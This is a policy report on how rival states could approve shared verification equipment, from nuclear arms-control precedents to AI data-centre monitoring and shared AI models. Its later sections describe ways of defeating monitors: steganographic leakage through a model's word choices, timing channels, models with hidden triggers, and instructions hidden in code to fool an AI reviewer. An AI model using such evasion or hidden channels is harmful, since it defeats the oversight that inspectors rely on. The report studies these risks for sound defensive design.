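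Some American projects have been as quick as the PLA's, measured from the contract. Gemini launched on GenAI.mil 148 days after its contract, within the PLA's range of three to six months. That launch was for millions of people, while many of the PLA's projects were small experiments. ChatGPT took far longer, so American times alone vary by a factor of three.

| Purchase | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Type of figure |
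|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many PLA AI projects | Contract | Supplier finishes | 3 to 6 months | Requirement |
| Gemini on GenAI.mil | Contract announcement | Open to all staff | 148 days | Result |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | First report of the contract | Open to all staff | 440 days | Result |
| Defense Innovation Unit | Solicitation | Contract | 60 to 90 days | Target |
| NATO's Maven | Requirement | Contract | 6 months | Result |
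| Britain's Commercial X | Unclear | Contract | 50 days, or 4 to 6 months | Reported averages |

China may have an advantage with the models themselves. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a contractor can download a model and install it on an isolated network without negotiating with the developer. This lets the PLA avoid the kind of dispute over permitted uses that kept Claude off GenAI.mil. American agencies could also use open-weight models, but they have mostly relied on companies that don't publish the weights of their best models.

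Chinese military researchers also want careful tests. According to Cheung and Lau, those who favour DeepSeek told colleagues that the PLA must first verify its claimed advantages itself. Others reported that one of DeepSeek's models sometimes suggested overly aggressive attacks, and that some evaluations had used too few tests to support firm conclusions. Some worried about leaks and tampering because parts of the software are open to everyone. In October 2025, Cheung and Lau still described adoption as "nascent".

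The PLA therefore seems quick to request new AI and order small trials. It may also be quick to approve the results, but these notices don't show that. To compare the two countries fairly, researchers would need to know when PLA units accepted finished tools and when security officials allowed those tools onto secret networks. CSET could start by matching the requests and award notices it has collected, which might at least show how long the PLA takes to choose a supplier.

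### Russian certification and source code

Russia divides security certification mainly between two agencies. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which is under the defence ministry, certifies products that protect information, such as firewalls and secure operating systems. The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, certifies encryption. The defence ministry separately certifies products that the armed forces use. A military AI tool with built-in encryption might need approval from more than one of these bodies.

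A company that wants an FSTEC certificate applies to the agency, and an accredited laboratory then tests the product. A separate certification body checks the laboratory's work before FSTEC decides. FSTEC sorts products into six levels of trust and reserves the top three for systems that hold state secrets. For the more demanding levels, the laboratory examines the source code for weaknesses and hidden functions. A certificate lasts up to five years.

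It is hard to say how long certification takes. FSTEC's public register dates its certificates, but the wait begins when the company applies, and much of it depends on how many faults the laboratory finds. A source code review can't show how an AI tool's model will answer, because that depends on the model's weights.

At least one product has satisfied both Russian and American officials. Reuters reported in October 2017 that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American company, had let the Russian firm Echelon review the source code of ArcSight for FSTEC. ArcSight warns security staff about attacks on their networks, and the Pentagon was using it at the time. HPE said the review happened at its own site outside Russia and no code left the premises.

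Security experts told Reuters that the review could have helped Russia find weaknesses in software that protected American forces. Symantec, another American security company, had already stopped allowing such reviews because it thought one of the laboratories was too close to the Russian government. In 2018 Congress required the Pentagon's technology suppliers to disclose whether they had let certain foreign governments examine their code. A company that allows such a review to get a Russian certificate may therefore have to answer more questions from the Pentagon.

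## How rival states have approved shared inspection equipment

Shared inspection equipment is harder to approve than ArcSight, the American software whose code a Russian company reviewed. ArcSight had to satisfy each government separately, for its own purposes, while inspection equipment requires both governments to trust the same device at the same time. The fullest record comes from nuclear arms control, where American and Soviet (later Russian) officials worked for decades on devices that could check a missile or warhead without revealing its design.

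Suppose a state has promised to dismantle some warheads and presents a sealed container that it says holds the plutonium from one of them. The other state wants to measure it. The host, which owns the plutonium, fears that secrets recorded by the detector will leave the building, while the inspector fears that the detector will confirm the host's claim whatever is in the container. Host certification is the host's finding that the equipment is safe and won't leak secrets, and inspector authentication is the inspector's finding that it is genuine and reports its measurements accurately.

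The host needs to know that a shared inspection device won't leak secrets, and the inspector needs to know that its readings are accurate. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains that either concern is fairly easy to settle alone. Settling both is harder because whoever handles the device last could have altered it. An inspector might hide a transmitter inside, and a host might change the software so that it always reports plutonium. Both sides therefore want to be the last to examine the device in private, but only one can be.

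The host demands total confidence, while the inspector has to accept "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, think this is less unfair than it sounds, because either side can veto the design and, under most treaties, the host will later be the inspector.

### How an information barrier works

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons. The energies of the gamma rays show which isotopes are present, and the neutrons help to show how much plutonium there is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, routinely takes both measurements on civilian plutonium, but the full readings from a warhead component would reveal classified details.

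An information barrier surrounds the detectors with hardware, software and procedures that let out only an agreed answer. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe a design that American, Russian and IAEA experts worked out together. It answers three questions with yes or no. Is there plutonium in the container? Is there less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, as in weapons? Is the mass above an agreed minimum? A measurement goes like this:

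1. The operators measure the background radiation and some known sources to check that the detectors work.
2. The host puts the sealed container into a shielded enclosure. The system starts in its secure mode, with no screen or printer attached.
3. The detectors send their readings to simple computers in a shielded cabinet. These computers have no hard drives, keep the readings only in memory that empties when the power goes off, and run software from chips that nobody can rewrite.
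4. The software compares the readings with the agreed thresholds.
5. A one-way link carries the answers out of the cabinet to the display.
6. If anyone breaks into the system during a secure measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power and the readings disappear.

A barrier that hides secrets also makes faults harder to diagnose. Two prototypes built by American engineers had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, although the inspector would then need proof that the host wasn't using it to interfere.

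### What each side checks

Hirsch, MacArthur and Whiteson point out in *A vulnerability assessment of a general attribute measurement system* (2001) that the host has to examine the building as well as the device for certification. The host looks for radio, light or sound signals that could escape, memory that keeps data after the power goes off, and faults that could reveal more than the agreed answer.

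The inspector wants to compare the device with its drawings and test it on plutonium with known properties. Warhead components would be the most realistic test objects, but the inspector isn't allowed to measure those independently. The experts solved this by adding an open mode, which shows all the readings when the container holds unclassified plutonium. If the device gives correct results in open mode, the inspector has some reason to trust it in secure mode, as long as it works the same way in both.

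The designers of a system built at Sarov, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, dealt with that condition by using two computers. One controlled the system and received the signal for open or secure mode. The other made the measurements and could send data to the control computer but receive none from it, so the measuring software could not behave differently when the material was secret.

*AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes how American observers checked this system in June 2009. They were not allowed into the secure area, so they stayed in a conference room and watched video of each morning's measurements that afternoon. To make sure the video was genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera, and gave them objects nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, to show on film. They also chose which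 plutonium sample the operators would measure next, and once asked for an empty container in place of the calibration sources.

Another Russian institute had already measured the samples and sent its data to the United States for checking. It then sealed the containers, and the seals were checked at Sarov. These precautions made cheating harder, but Thron and colleagues accept that such layers of evidence generally don't give absolute confidence.

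### Choosing between identical copies

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way around the problem of the last look. The two states design the device together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home and dismantle. Both sides seal the remaining copies in storage as spares, and together they test the copy picked for the measurement and use it. The host can let the inspector take a copy home because that copy has never been near a secret object.

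Suppose the host has secretly altered five of ten copies, and the inspector picks one at random to use and another to dismantle. The chance that the used copy is altered and the dismantled one is clean is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent. Altering more or fewer copies would lower the host's odds. If the inspector dismantles three copies, the host's best chance falls to about 13 percent. A state that expected to lose the whole treaty if caught would probably find either gamble unattractive.

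The calculation assumes that dismantling a copy would reveal any change, and that nobody swaps or alters the chosen copy afterwards. The second assumption is hard to guarantee because the device sits in the host's building, so the inspector has to rely on seals and tamper-evident cases between the choice and the measurement. MacArthur and colleagues also warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities "are not well understood".

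### The precedents

| Equipment | Start | Result | Time | Technical delay | Political delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray system at Votkinsk | Inspections began in July 1988 | In use by the end of March 1990 | About 21 months | Construction, shipping and testing until January 1990 | About two months of dispute over its operation |
| Neutron detector for the same treaty | Benchmark measurements in summer 1989 | Procedures agreed on 21 December 1989 | Up to six months | Special visits to two missile bases | None reported |
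| Trilateral Initiative | 17 September 1996 | Ended in September 2002 without use | Six years | New methods for measuring secret plutonium | Both governments lost interest |
| Sarov measurement system | Expert work began in December 1997 | Demonstrated in June 2009 | Eleven and a half years | Development, testing and staff turnover | Budgets and policy decisions |
| Open Skies digital cameras | Intensive work began in 2006 | First treaty flight in July 2014 | About eight years | New standards, then a new camera | Eight months waiting for the US signature |
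| UK-Norway information barrier | Early 2007 | Still a laboratory device in April 2015 | More than eight years, unfinished | Limits on sharing nuclear knowledge, then plutonium tests | Little conflict, but no treaty needed it |

### Votkinsk and the missiles on trains

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let the United States station inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. The factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. To tell the two missiles apart, the United States wanted to X-ray departing railcars with a system called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage.

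In June 1989, a year into the inspections, Soviet officials still had to approve CargoScan's technical documents and finish its buildings, according to an official history posted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans then had to ship and test the equipment, and Soviet officials had to approve it and the operating procedures. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that month that complex instruments had caused delays and that the United States had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill".

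The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on equipment and procedures on 21 December 1989. The Americans installed CargoScan's X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the system ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected to storing images on magnetic tape, to the joint operating procedures and to the X-ray safety rules. The American commander replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised CargoScan.

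On 1 March the Americans asked to scan a railcar carrying a missile, and the Soviets refused. The car stayed in a building at the site, under constant American observation, until plant officials took it away unscanned on 9 March. Two more cars left the same day without being X-rayed, although inspectors examined them by hand. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and the two governments sent experts to the plant. After five days of talks they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed CargoScan to do. The system was in use by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists history.

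Most of the 21 months therefore went to building, shipping and testing. The final dispute was short but endangered the treaty's reputation. Lifflander (2015) writes that CargoScan was the only part of the verification system behind schedule, and that American opponents of the treaty used the delay to argue that nobody could verify peace. The experts took only five days to settle objections that officials at the site had failed to resolve, perhaps because the experts had their governments' authority to compromise.

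The same treaty produced a quicker approval. SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside but had different warheads, which a neutron detector could tell apart. In summer 1989 an American team measured both types at Soviet bases. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the standard for later inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. The December memorandum set out how inspectors would use the detector, which was much simpler than CargoScan and needed no building or railway line.

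### The Trilateral Initiative and Sarov

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began looking for a way to put plutonium from weapons under international inspection. They held 98 joint events over six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). In June 1999 American experts showed a first prototype at Los Alamos to stimulate discussion, but neither country had approved it for use on secret objects.

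Fourteen months later, in August 2000, American laboratories demonstrated another system to a Russian delegation and used it on a real US weapon component. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) reports that the United States had certified the system for that facility and documented it as if Russia would authenticate it. One state could thus build and certify a device fairly quickly when it controlled the design, construction and certification decision. Russia never had to decide whether the evidence was enough to rely on in an inspection.

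Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that Russia and the United States were close to a model agreement by November 2001. Technical disagreements had slowed the work, and a separate US-Russian plutonium deal in 2000 had drawn political attention away. The Bush and Putin governments were less interested than their predecessors, and the parties closed the project in 2002. Their joint working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent inspections.

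That finding suggests politics stopped the initiative, though it comes from people who had spent six years on the project. Shea also acknowledges that significant practical issues remained. The parties had not yet built a system that both approved for regular use.

The technical work continued with the Sarov system. The three parties shared in its early design, the United States paid for it and the Russians built it. In June 2005, Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues reported in *Progress of the AVNG System* that they had made the main parts and were waiting for Los Alamos to export the measuring equipment. The finished system was demonstrated four years later. By then Russia had certified it for the facility, but no agreement allowed anyone to use it for inspections.

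Luke (2010), who worked on the project from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calls its eleven and a half years "much too long" in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*. The experts met twice a year in the early stages and spoke by telephone every month, but many left during the project, which caused some of the delay. Luke adds that the experts also depended on budgets and policy makers. Without dates for each decision, it is hard to tell how much of the time was due to technical causes and how much to political ones.

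Part of the early work was easy because both countries already agreed on what to measure and that all of it was sensitive, so Russia did not have to work out which readings could safely be released. Luke doubts that experts can usefully design an information barrier before they know which treaty it will serve. Rival states that start work on equipment before negotiators agree on what to check may therefore have to redo part of it.

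### Open Skies cameras

Under the Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, member states could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to take photographs. The observing state normally brought its own aircraft and cameras, so the observed state had to be sure that they would not capture more detail than the treaty allowed. The limit was a resolution of 30 centimetres, which is fine enough to show a tank but not its antenna.

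A camera's resolution is much easier to check than a secret property of a warhead. States photograph a striped target from different heights to find the lowest altitude at which the camera stays within the resolution limit. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) lists five steps for approving a digital camera: test flights, documentation of the hardware and software, a demonstration for the other states, a meeting to resolve questions, and the certification event itself. On a real flight, inspectors from the observed state fly on board and check the altitude. Both sides then watch as the images are processed and copied and the raw data is erased.

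The Open Skies Treaty's sensor working group restarted in 2005 after more than seven years of inactivity, according to the OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010). It began intensive work on digital cameras in 2006. The group heard from seven camera makers, ran workshops and arranged test flights before completing the necessary decisions in 2010. A dispute between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus's application to join then paralysed the treaty's commission from January 2011 to July 2012, though it is unclear whether this delayed any camera.

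Russia presented the first digital camera system for certification in 2013. Spitzer reports that the United States took eight months longer to sign because some of its agencies suspected that the camera could gather too much information. Other officials eventually persuaded them that a resolution of 30 centimetres meant the same on a digital camera as on film. The agencies still had a point, since the digital images were in colour and easier to process. All the member states had certified the camera by 2 June 2014, according to TASS's *US certifies Russia’s new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*. Russia first used it on a treaty flight that July.

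The same camera caused trouble again in September 2018, when Russia sought approval for it on a new type of aircraft. Of the 23 countries at the certification, only the United States refused to sign, which was enough to block approval. It gave no reason at the time, and an American official later told the Senate that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. It signed on 24 September, 13 days after refusing, according to Reif (2018), in *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*. (Spitzer dates the signature to 26 September.)

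The United States was even slower with its own digital cameras. It had argued for them since 2005 but signed a contract only in February 2016, after budget delays. In 2019 it expected certification in late 2020 or early 2021. It left the treaty in November 2020, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*.

### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway are allies, so their project shows how long this work can take even without hostility. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still limited what Britain could share, because it forbids Britain to help Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, to acquire them. The partners therefore began with cobalt-60, a radioactive substitute for plutonium that they could discuss freely. They tested prototypes in May and June 2009 and used them in a mock inspection that June, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*.

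The United Kingdom and Norway tested their inspection device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in autumn 2012, made its results more accurate and tested it again in 2014. The two governments reported in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that it could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. They were still working out how to interpret its results in a real inspection, where the inspectors would not know what was in the container.

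A mock inspection in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment revealed other problems. The Norwegian inspectors did not receive plans of the building, and the hosts would not discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work there. Fire and explosives rules also limited their time in the facility and made it harder for them to talk to one another.

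The two governments concluded that a real facility would probably have to change its procedures, which could take a long time because every domestic regulator would have to agree. Approving the device is therefore only part of the wait, because the state's safety officials, security officials and site managers may each also need to approve how inspectors use it.

### Simple and old processors

White's review suggests that ordinary commercial equipment is easier to build with but harder to authenticate. One American system, built between 2005 and 2008, ran Windows and started from a disc holding about 400 megabytes, while each computer in the August 2000 system ran from software small enough for a floppy disk. A hostile programmer has far more places to hide something in 400 megabytes. Commercial products do have the advantage that buyers can pick them anonymously from a shop and many other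 customers have tested them.

In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser tried to combine openness with wide use. They built an information barrier on the Red Pitaya, a small computer board, and proposed that states use common, heavily tested hardware and software for different kinds of inspection. Experts could then examine one platform thoroughly instead of starting again with each new device.

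In 2019, Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Its designers could hardly have planted a secret switch to cheat in warhead inspections that nobody had yet imagined. The chip also has only a few thousand transistors, so experts can compare its circuits with the known design under a microscope. This approach suits a device that compares a few numbers with a threshold. It can't protect against later tampering with the chip or its software, so the parties would still need seals and random selection.

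### Britain's test of Huawei's code

Telecom networks provide a test of whether inspectors with plenty of access and time can trust a foreign supplier's software. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, England, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and examined the company's source code for weaknesses. A board led by a senior British cyber security official has overseen the work since 2014.

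Inspectors review source code, the text that programmers write, but a network runs machine instructions that a build process produces from it. To know that the code in use came from the code they reviewed, inspectors have to repeat that process and get an identical result. The oversight board reported in 2018 that the centre could not yet show this for the products in British networks, largely because Huawei's build process was too complex and poorly controlled. The board therefore offered only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment. In 2019 it reported that the problem remained and that it had found serious defects in Huawei's software engineering.

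The centre did not conclude that the Chinese state had caused these defects. Poor engineering was enough to prevent authentication, even though the supplier wanted to sell its products. States that share a device should therefore agree on a repeatable build process before anyone writes much code, because adding one to a large product later is hard.

Political and trade decisions then overtook the technical work. In July 2020 the British government ordered telecom companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It acted after new American sanctions cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers, which made its future products harder to assess.

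### How far six cases support a base rate

Three of the six arms control cases ended in accepted use. Even if the six were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 12 to 88 percent, too wide to be much help. The Trilateral Initiative and the Sarov system are not fully separate cases, because they shared experts and a design, and Britain and Norway are not rivals. Most of the accounts come from people who took part, and projects that failed early may have left no public papers.

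The count also depends on the definition of success. Sarov's designers met their technical goal, and Russia certified the result, but no inspector ever relied on it. Treating that as a success gives four out of six, while leaving out Britain and Norway and including Sarov in the Trilateral Initiative gives three out of four.

Of the six devices, the three that were accepted all served treaties that were already in force and gave inspectors a right to use such equipment. The other three were developed for agreements that were never reached. But the accepted devices also measured less secret things: a missile's dimensions, its neutron count and objects visible from the air. Six cases are too few to show which difference mattered more.

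The accepted devices took from a few months to eight years to win approval, though these times are measured from different starting points. Once the equipment was ready and a treaty was in force, political objections caused three delays, of 13 days, about two months and eight months. These were short compared with the years spent on design, construction and testing. In the Trilateral Initiative, where no treaty required the equipment, a loss of political interest ended the project.

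The record may not transfer well to other technologies. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspections rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent yet.

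## What rival states would have to approve in a shared AI tool

Training a frontier model leaves physical evidence because it takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. These chips fill large buildings, use a lot of electricity and constantly exchange data. Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement therefore focus on data centres. A state might have to show, for example, that it isn't secretly training a model above an agreed size.

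*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two parts. The inspecting state has to check that the other state's declared AI work is what that state says it is, and it has to look for undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper uses earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually be enough on its own for both checks.

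### Six layers of verification

| Layer | What both states would have to approve | Where it sits | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | The chip's design, built-in software and manufacturer | Inside every AI chip | Records of the models and code the chip ran | Some features are common, but not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | The taps, the analysis software and a secure cluster to run it on | On the cables between AI chips | Data the chips exchange, including parts of a model | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware |
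| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors, and a secure cluster for repeating samples of the work | Around the chips, for example on the power supply | How hard the chips are working; the cluster also handles code and data | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Rules on what staff may report, to whom and with what protection | A reporting channel outside the employer's control | Anything the staff know | Nearly ready; effect uncertain |
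| Interviews | The topics, the place and who may attend | A neutral place | Anything the staff let slip | Nearly ready; effect uncertain |
| National intelligence | Nothing, though a treaty can ban interference | Each state's own agencies | Whatever an agency can find | In use; hard for others to check |

Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence need no shared device, so engineers would have little to approve, but security officials might still object. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A state would then be letting foreign inspectors reward its own staff for reporting on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government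 could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, though its presence might frighten the researcher into silence.

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so relying on chip features would require China to trust an American product to report on Chinese data centres. The United States would also have to trust that product after China had held it for years. Network taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because the states could design them for the purpose and attach them to existing chips.

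But both layers need a secure cluster where the states can examine the evidence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise combines simple verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked. The cluster would probably be harder to approve than the taps or meters because it would handle the host's actual models, code and data.

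Two states would probably also have to approve all this themselves. Uppsala University (2026) found that the parties to bilateral treaties inspect each other 95 percent of the time, rather than use an international organisation's inspectors. A neutral body that could certify equipment for both sides would therefore be unusual.

The location of a data centre affects how much an inspection reveals. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control often fails because proving compliance exposes other military secrets. This problem grows as a state integrates a technology into its armed forces. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and from other kinds of computing. A host could then admit inspectors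 without showing them anything unrelated to the agreement.

### A gateway without a shared processor

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that would record everything entering or leaving a data centre without showing it to the inspector. The gateway relies on hashes, short strings that a program computes from a message. Changing one letter of the message produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the message.

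The gateway would sit between the AI chips and the outside world, usually at a point where the host has already decrypted the traffic. It would handle an outgoing message like this:

1. Each state supplies its own random number generator. Both devices commit to a number, then reveal it, and the gateway combines the two, so neither state can choose the result.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of the message's header, such as port numbers, where the host could hide a code. It uses the shared random numbers, or zeros where the field is only padding.
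3. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder for the host to signal through their timing.
4. The inspector's processor computes a hash of a group of messages and sends only the hash to the inspector.
5. The host stores the original messages.

Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the host sends the matching messages to a secure cluster. The cluster repeats the AI work and checks whether it gets the same hashes. If the host misreported 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

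The host needs to know that the inspector's processor isn't sending out secrets along with the hashes. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light and has no processor, gives the host a copy of everything the inspector's processor sends. The host can compute the same hashes and compare them with that copy. The host also controls when the hashes are sent, so that the inspector's processor can't encode secrets in their timing. The inspector has a second splitter to check that the host hasn't changed the hashes.

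Each state can thus use processors it trusts and watch what the other's processors do. This matters because nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival that a chip has no hidden circuits. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post about a similar idea, claims that in decades of arms control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip that both could trust.

The design would make approval easier, but the host would still have to let a rival's processor read decrypted traffic inside its data centre. Even if the processor can't send the traffic out, it might store some. The host would probably insist on keeping or destroying the processor afterwards, so the inspector could not take it home to look for tampering.

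The hashes can also reveal secrets if each covers too little text. An AI model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and typically chooses each one from about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a standard message, the inspector could compute all 200,000 possible hashes and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip could guess sensible sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens per message or hashing many messages together.

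Storage would be affordable. For a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, the inspector would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and the host up to 1,260 petabytes of messages. The host's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost. These are upper limits, and sending or hashing messages in larger groups would greatly reduce them.

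### What the gateway could miss

The biggest known leak is in the AI's answers. A model can often choose between several equally natural words, and the host could use those choices to spell out a hidden message. Repeating the work exposes most of this, but computers round numbers slightly differently, so the checker has to tolerate some mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

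Software that gives the same answer every time it receives the same input would close most of this gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek published such software in 2026, which suggests it can work in a large commercial service. The host would also have to record details such as how it grouped users' requests, because these can change how the calculations are rounded.

A smaller leak would be almost impossible to close. The host could fake hardware failures and encode information in the moment each answer breaks off. This would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, far too little to smuggle out a model but enough for the result of a secret calculation. The gateway makes the results of secret work inside the data centre harder to get out, but it doesn't prevent that work or limit hidden messages coming in.

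The tap also works only if every signal passes through it. The host might bypass it using radio, power lines or even heat, so the states would need to agree on guards and sensors for the whole building. The secure cluster that repeats the work is a separate project. In principle, the states could put similar taps around the cluster's chips instead of trusting the chips.

Nobody has tested the gateway in hardware. The only working version is a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much. The individual parts are more mature. Engineers have built devices that rewrite headers at full speed, and Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of programmable network taps. A demonstration would probably be cheap, but a harder test would be to let intelligence agencies from both sides attack the gateway.

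### How mature the hardware is

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI. The ones that matter most for rival states are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | Main use | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Multilateral treaty | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Multilateral treaty | Usable now for rough detection |
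| Registry of AI chips | Multilateral treaty | Near-term |
| Tracking a chip's location by signal delay | Two-state agreement | Near-term |
| Remote proof of what a chip is running | Two-state agreement | Near-term for commercial use; needs research to resist a state |
| Counter for operations on each chip | Multilateral treaty | Needs research |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Multilateral treaty | Needs research |
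| Guard processor in a tamper-proof case | Multilateral treaty | Needs research |
| Several states' digital signatures before training can start | Multilateral treaty | Speculative |

Ansari concludes that many of the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Physical inspection is an important exception, although it takes a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring of a data centre. Power meters are also available, but their readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for them.

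These ratings are one researcher's reading of the public literature, and they may underestimate what states could build soon. The list has no separate entry for a gateway that covers a whole data centre. Baker and colleagues also think engineers could add some taps and sensors to existing chips, without waiting for a new generation to replace them. But they expect that states could probably evade all the technical layers until there is substantial progress on the remaining problems.

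Ansari argues that even a state could not secretly alter thousands of finished chips one by one, because each would take too much laboratory work. The greater danger is a hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing, which then appears in every chip. Choosing copies at random, as Los Alamos scientists proposed for warhead detectors, would not help unless the inspector could find the flaw by taking a chip apart.

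### Why a model is harder to approve than a sensor

States might also want to share an AI model that could look for banned research in a rival's code, interpret an ambiguous treaty clause or compare negotiating positions that the states won't show each other. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes neutral AI systems that would find agreements, settle disputes and monitor deals confidentially.

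A neutron detector performs one task, and experts can test it on a sample they already understand. A language model accepts almost any text, so nobody can test every input. Someone could train it to behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then favour one side.

Examining the model's weights would probably not reveal this. As *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains, developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Automated training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, and nobody can say with certainty why the model made a particular choice. Researchers are developing methods to translate weights into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz write that these methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept.

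A model can also be biased without sabotage. If an American company trained it mainly on American sources, it might interpret "defensive weapon" as Washington does. China could reasonably reject it even after finding no hidden trigger. The states could choose the training data together, but they would also have to watch the training, since the finished weights don't show exactly which data went in. The proof of training in Ansari's ranking would let them check the data by saving copies of the model during training and repeating parts of the process, but this method still needs research.

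A shared mediator would also be difficult to approve because both states would give it secrets, whereas in a warhead inspection only the host has a secret to protect. American security officials would have to approve a system that holds American secrets and that China helped to build, and Chinese officials would face the same problem in reverse.

Updates could invalidate the states' approval, because each new version of a model has different weights. The states could avoid repeated inspections by freezing one version for the life of the agreement, but each state would then have years to search for inputs that make the model err.

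### A model as a neutral third party

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, suggest that a model could replace a human intermediary whom both sides trust. The Google researchers' proposal has the two sides agree in advance on four things:

- The model, for example a particular version of an open one.
- The prompt, which tells the model what to do with the inputs.
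- The permitted inputs, such as two whole numbers.
- The permitted outputs, such as "first" or "second".

The model must keep no memory of what it reads, and the system around it must block any output except its answer. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and can answer only yes or no. A treaty inspector could use the same method to check whether a program trains a banned kind of model.

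Scher points out that if AI reviews code, the inspector has to know that the review happens every time it should, and the reviewer has to resist attempts to trick it. Trickery is a serious problem because the inspected state writes the code and could hide instructions to the reviewer in it. Scher and Thiergart propose that states jointly build an "evaluations bot" to test each other's models. They rate the feasibility of this kind of AI review as only medium and warn that models capable enough for the work may not be trustworthy.

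Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information, and twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one number out of a million. The states would therefore have to limit how many questions each could ask, as well as what the model could output.

Rival states could avoid approving a model if their question is simple. Cryptographers worked out decades ago how two people can learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth, and two states could compare numerical limits in a similar way. An AI model is useful mainly for free text, such as a ten-page list of conditions. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether a graph's colours followed a simple rule, and it was right only 35 percent of the time. Current models are much better, but an ordinary program can do this check perfectly and is easier to inspect.

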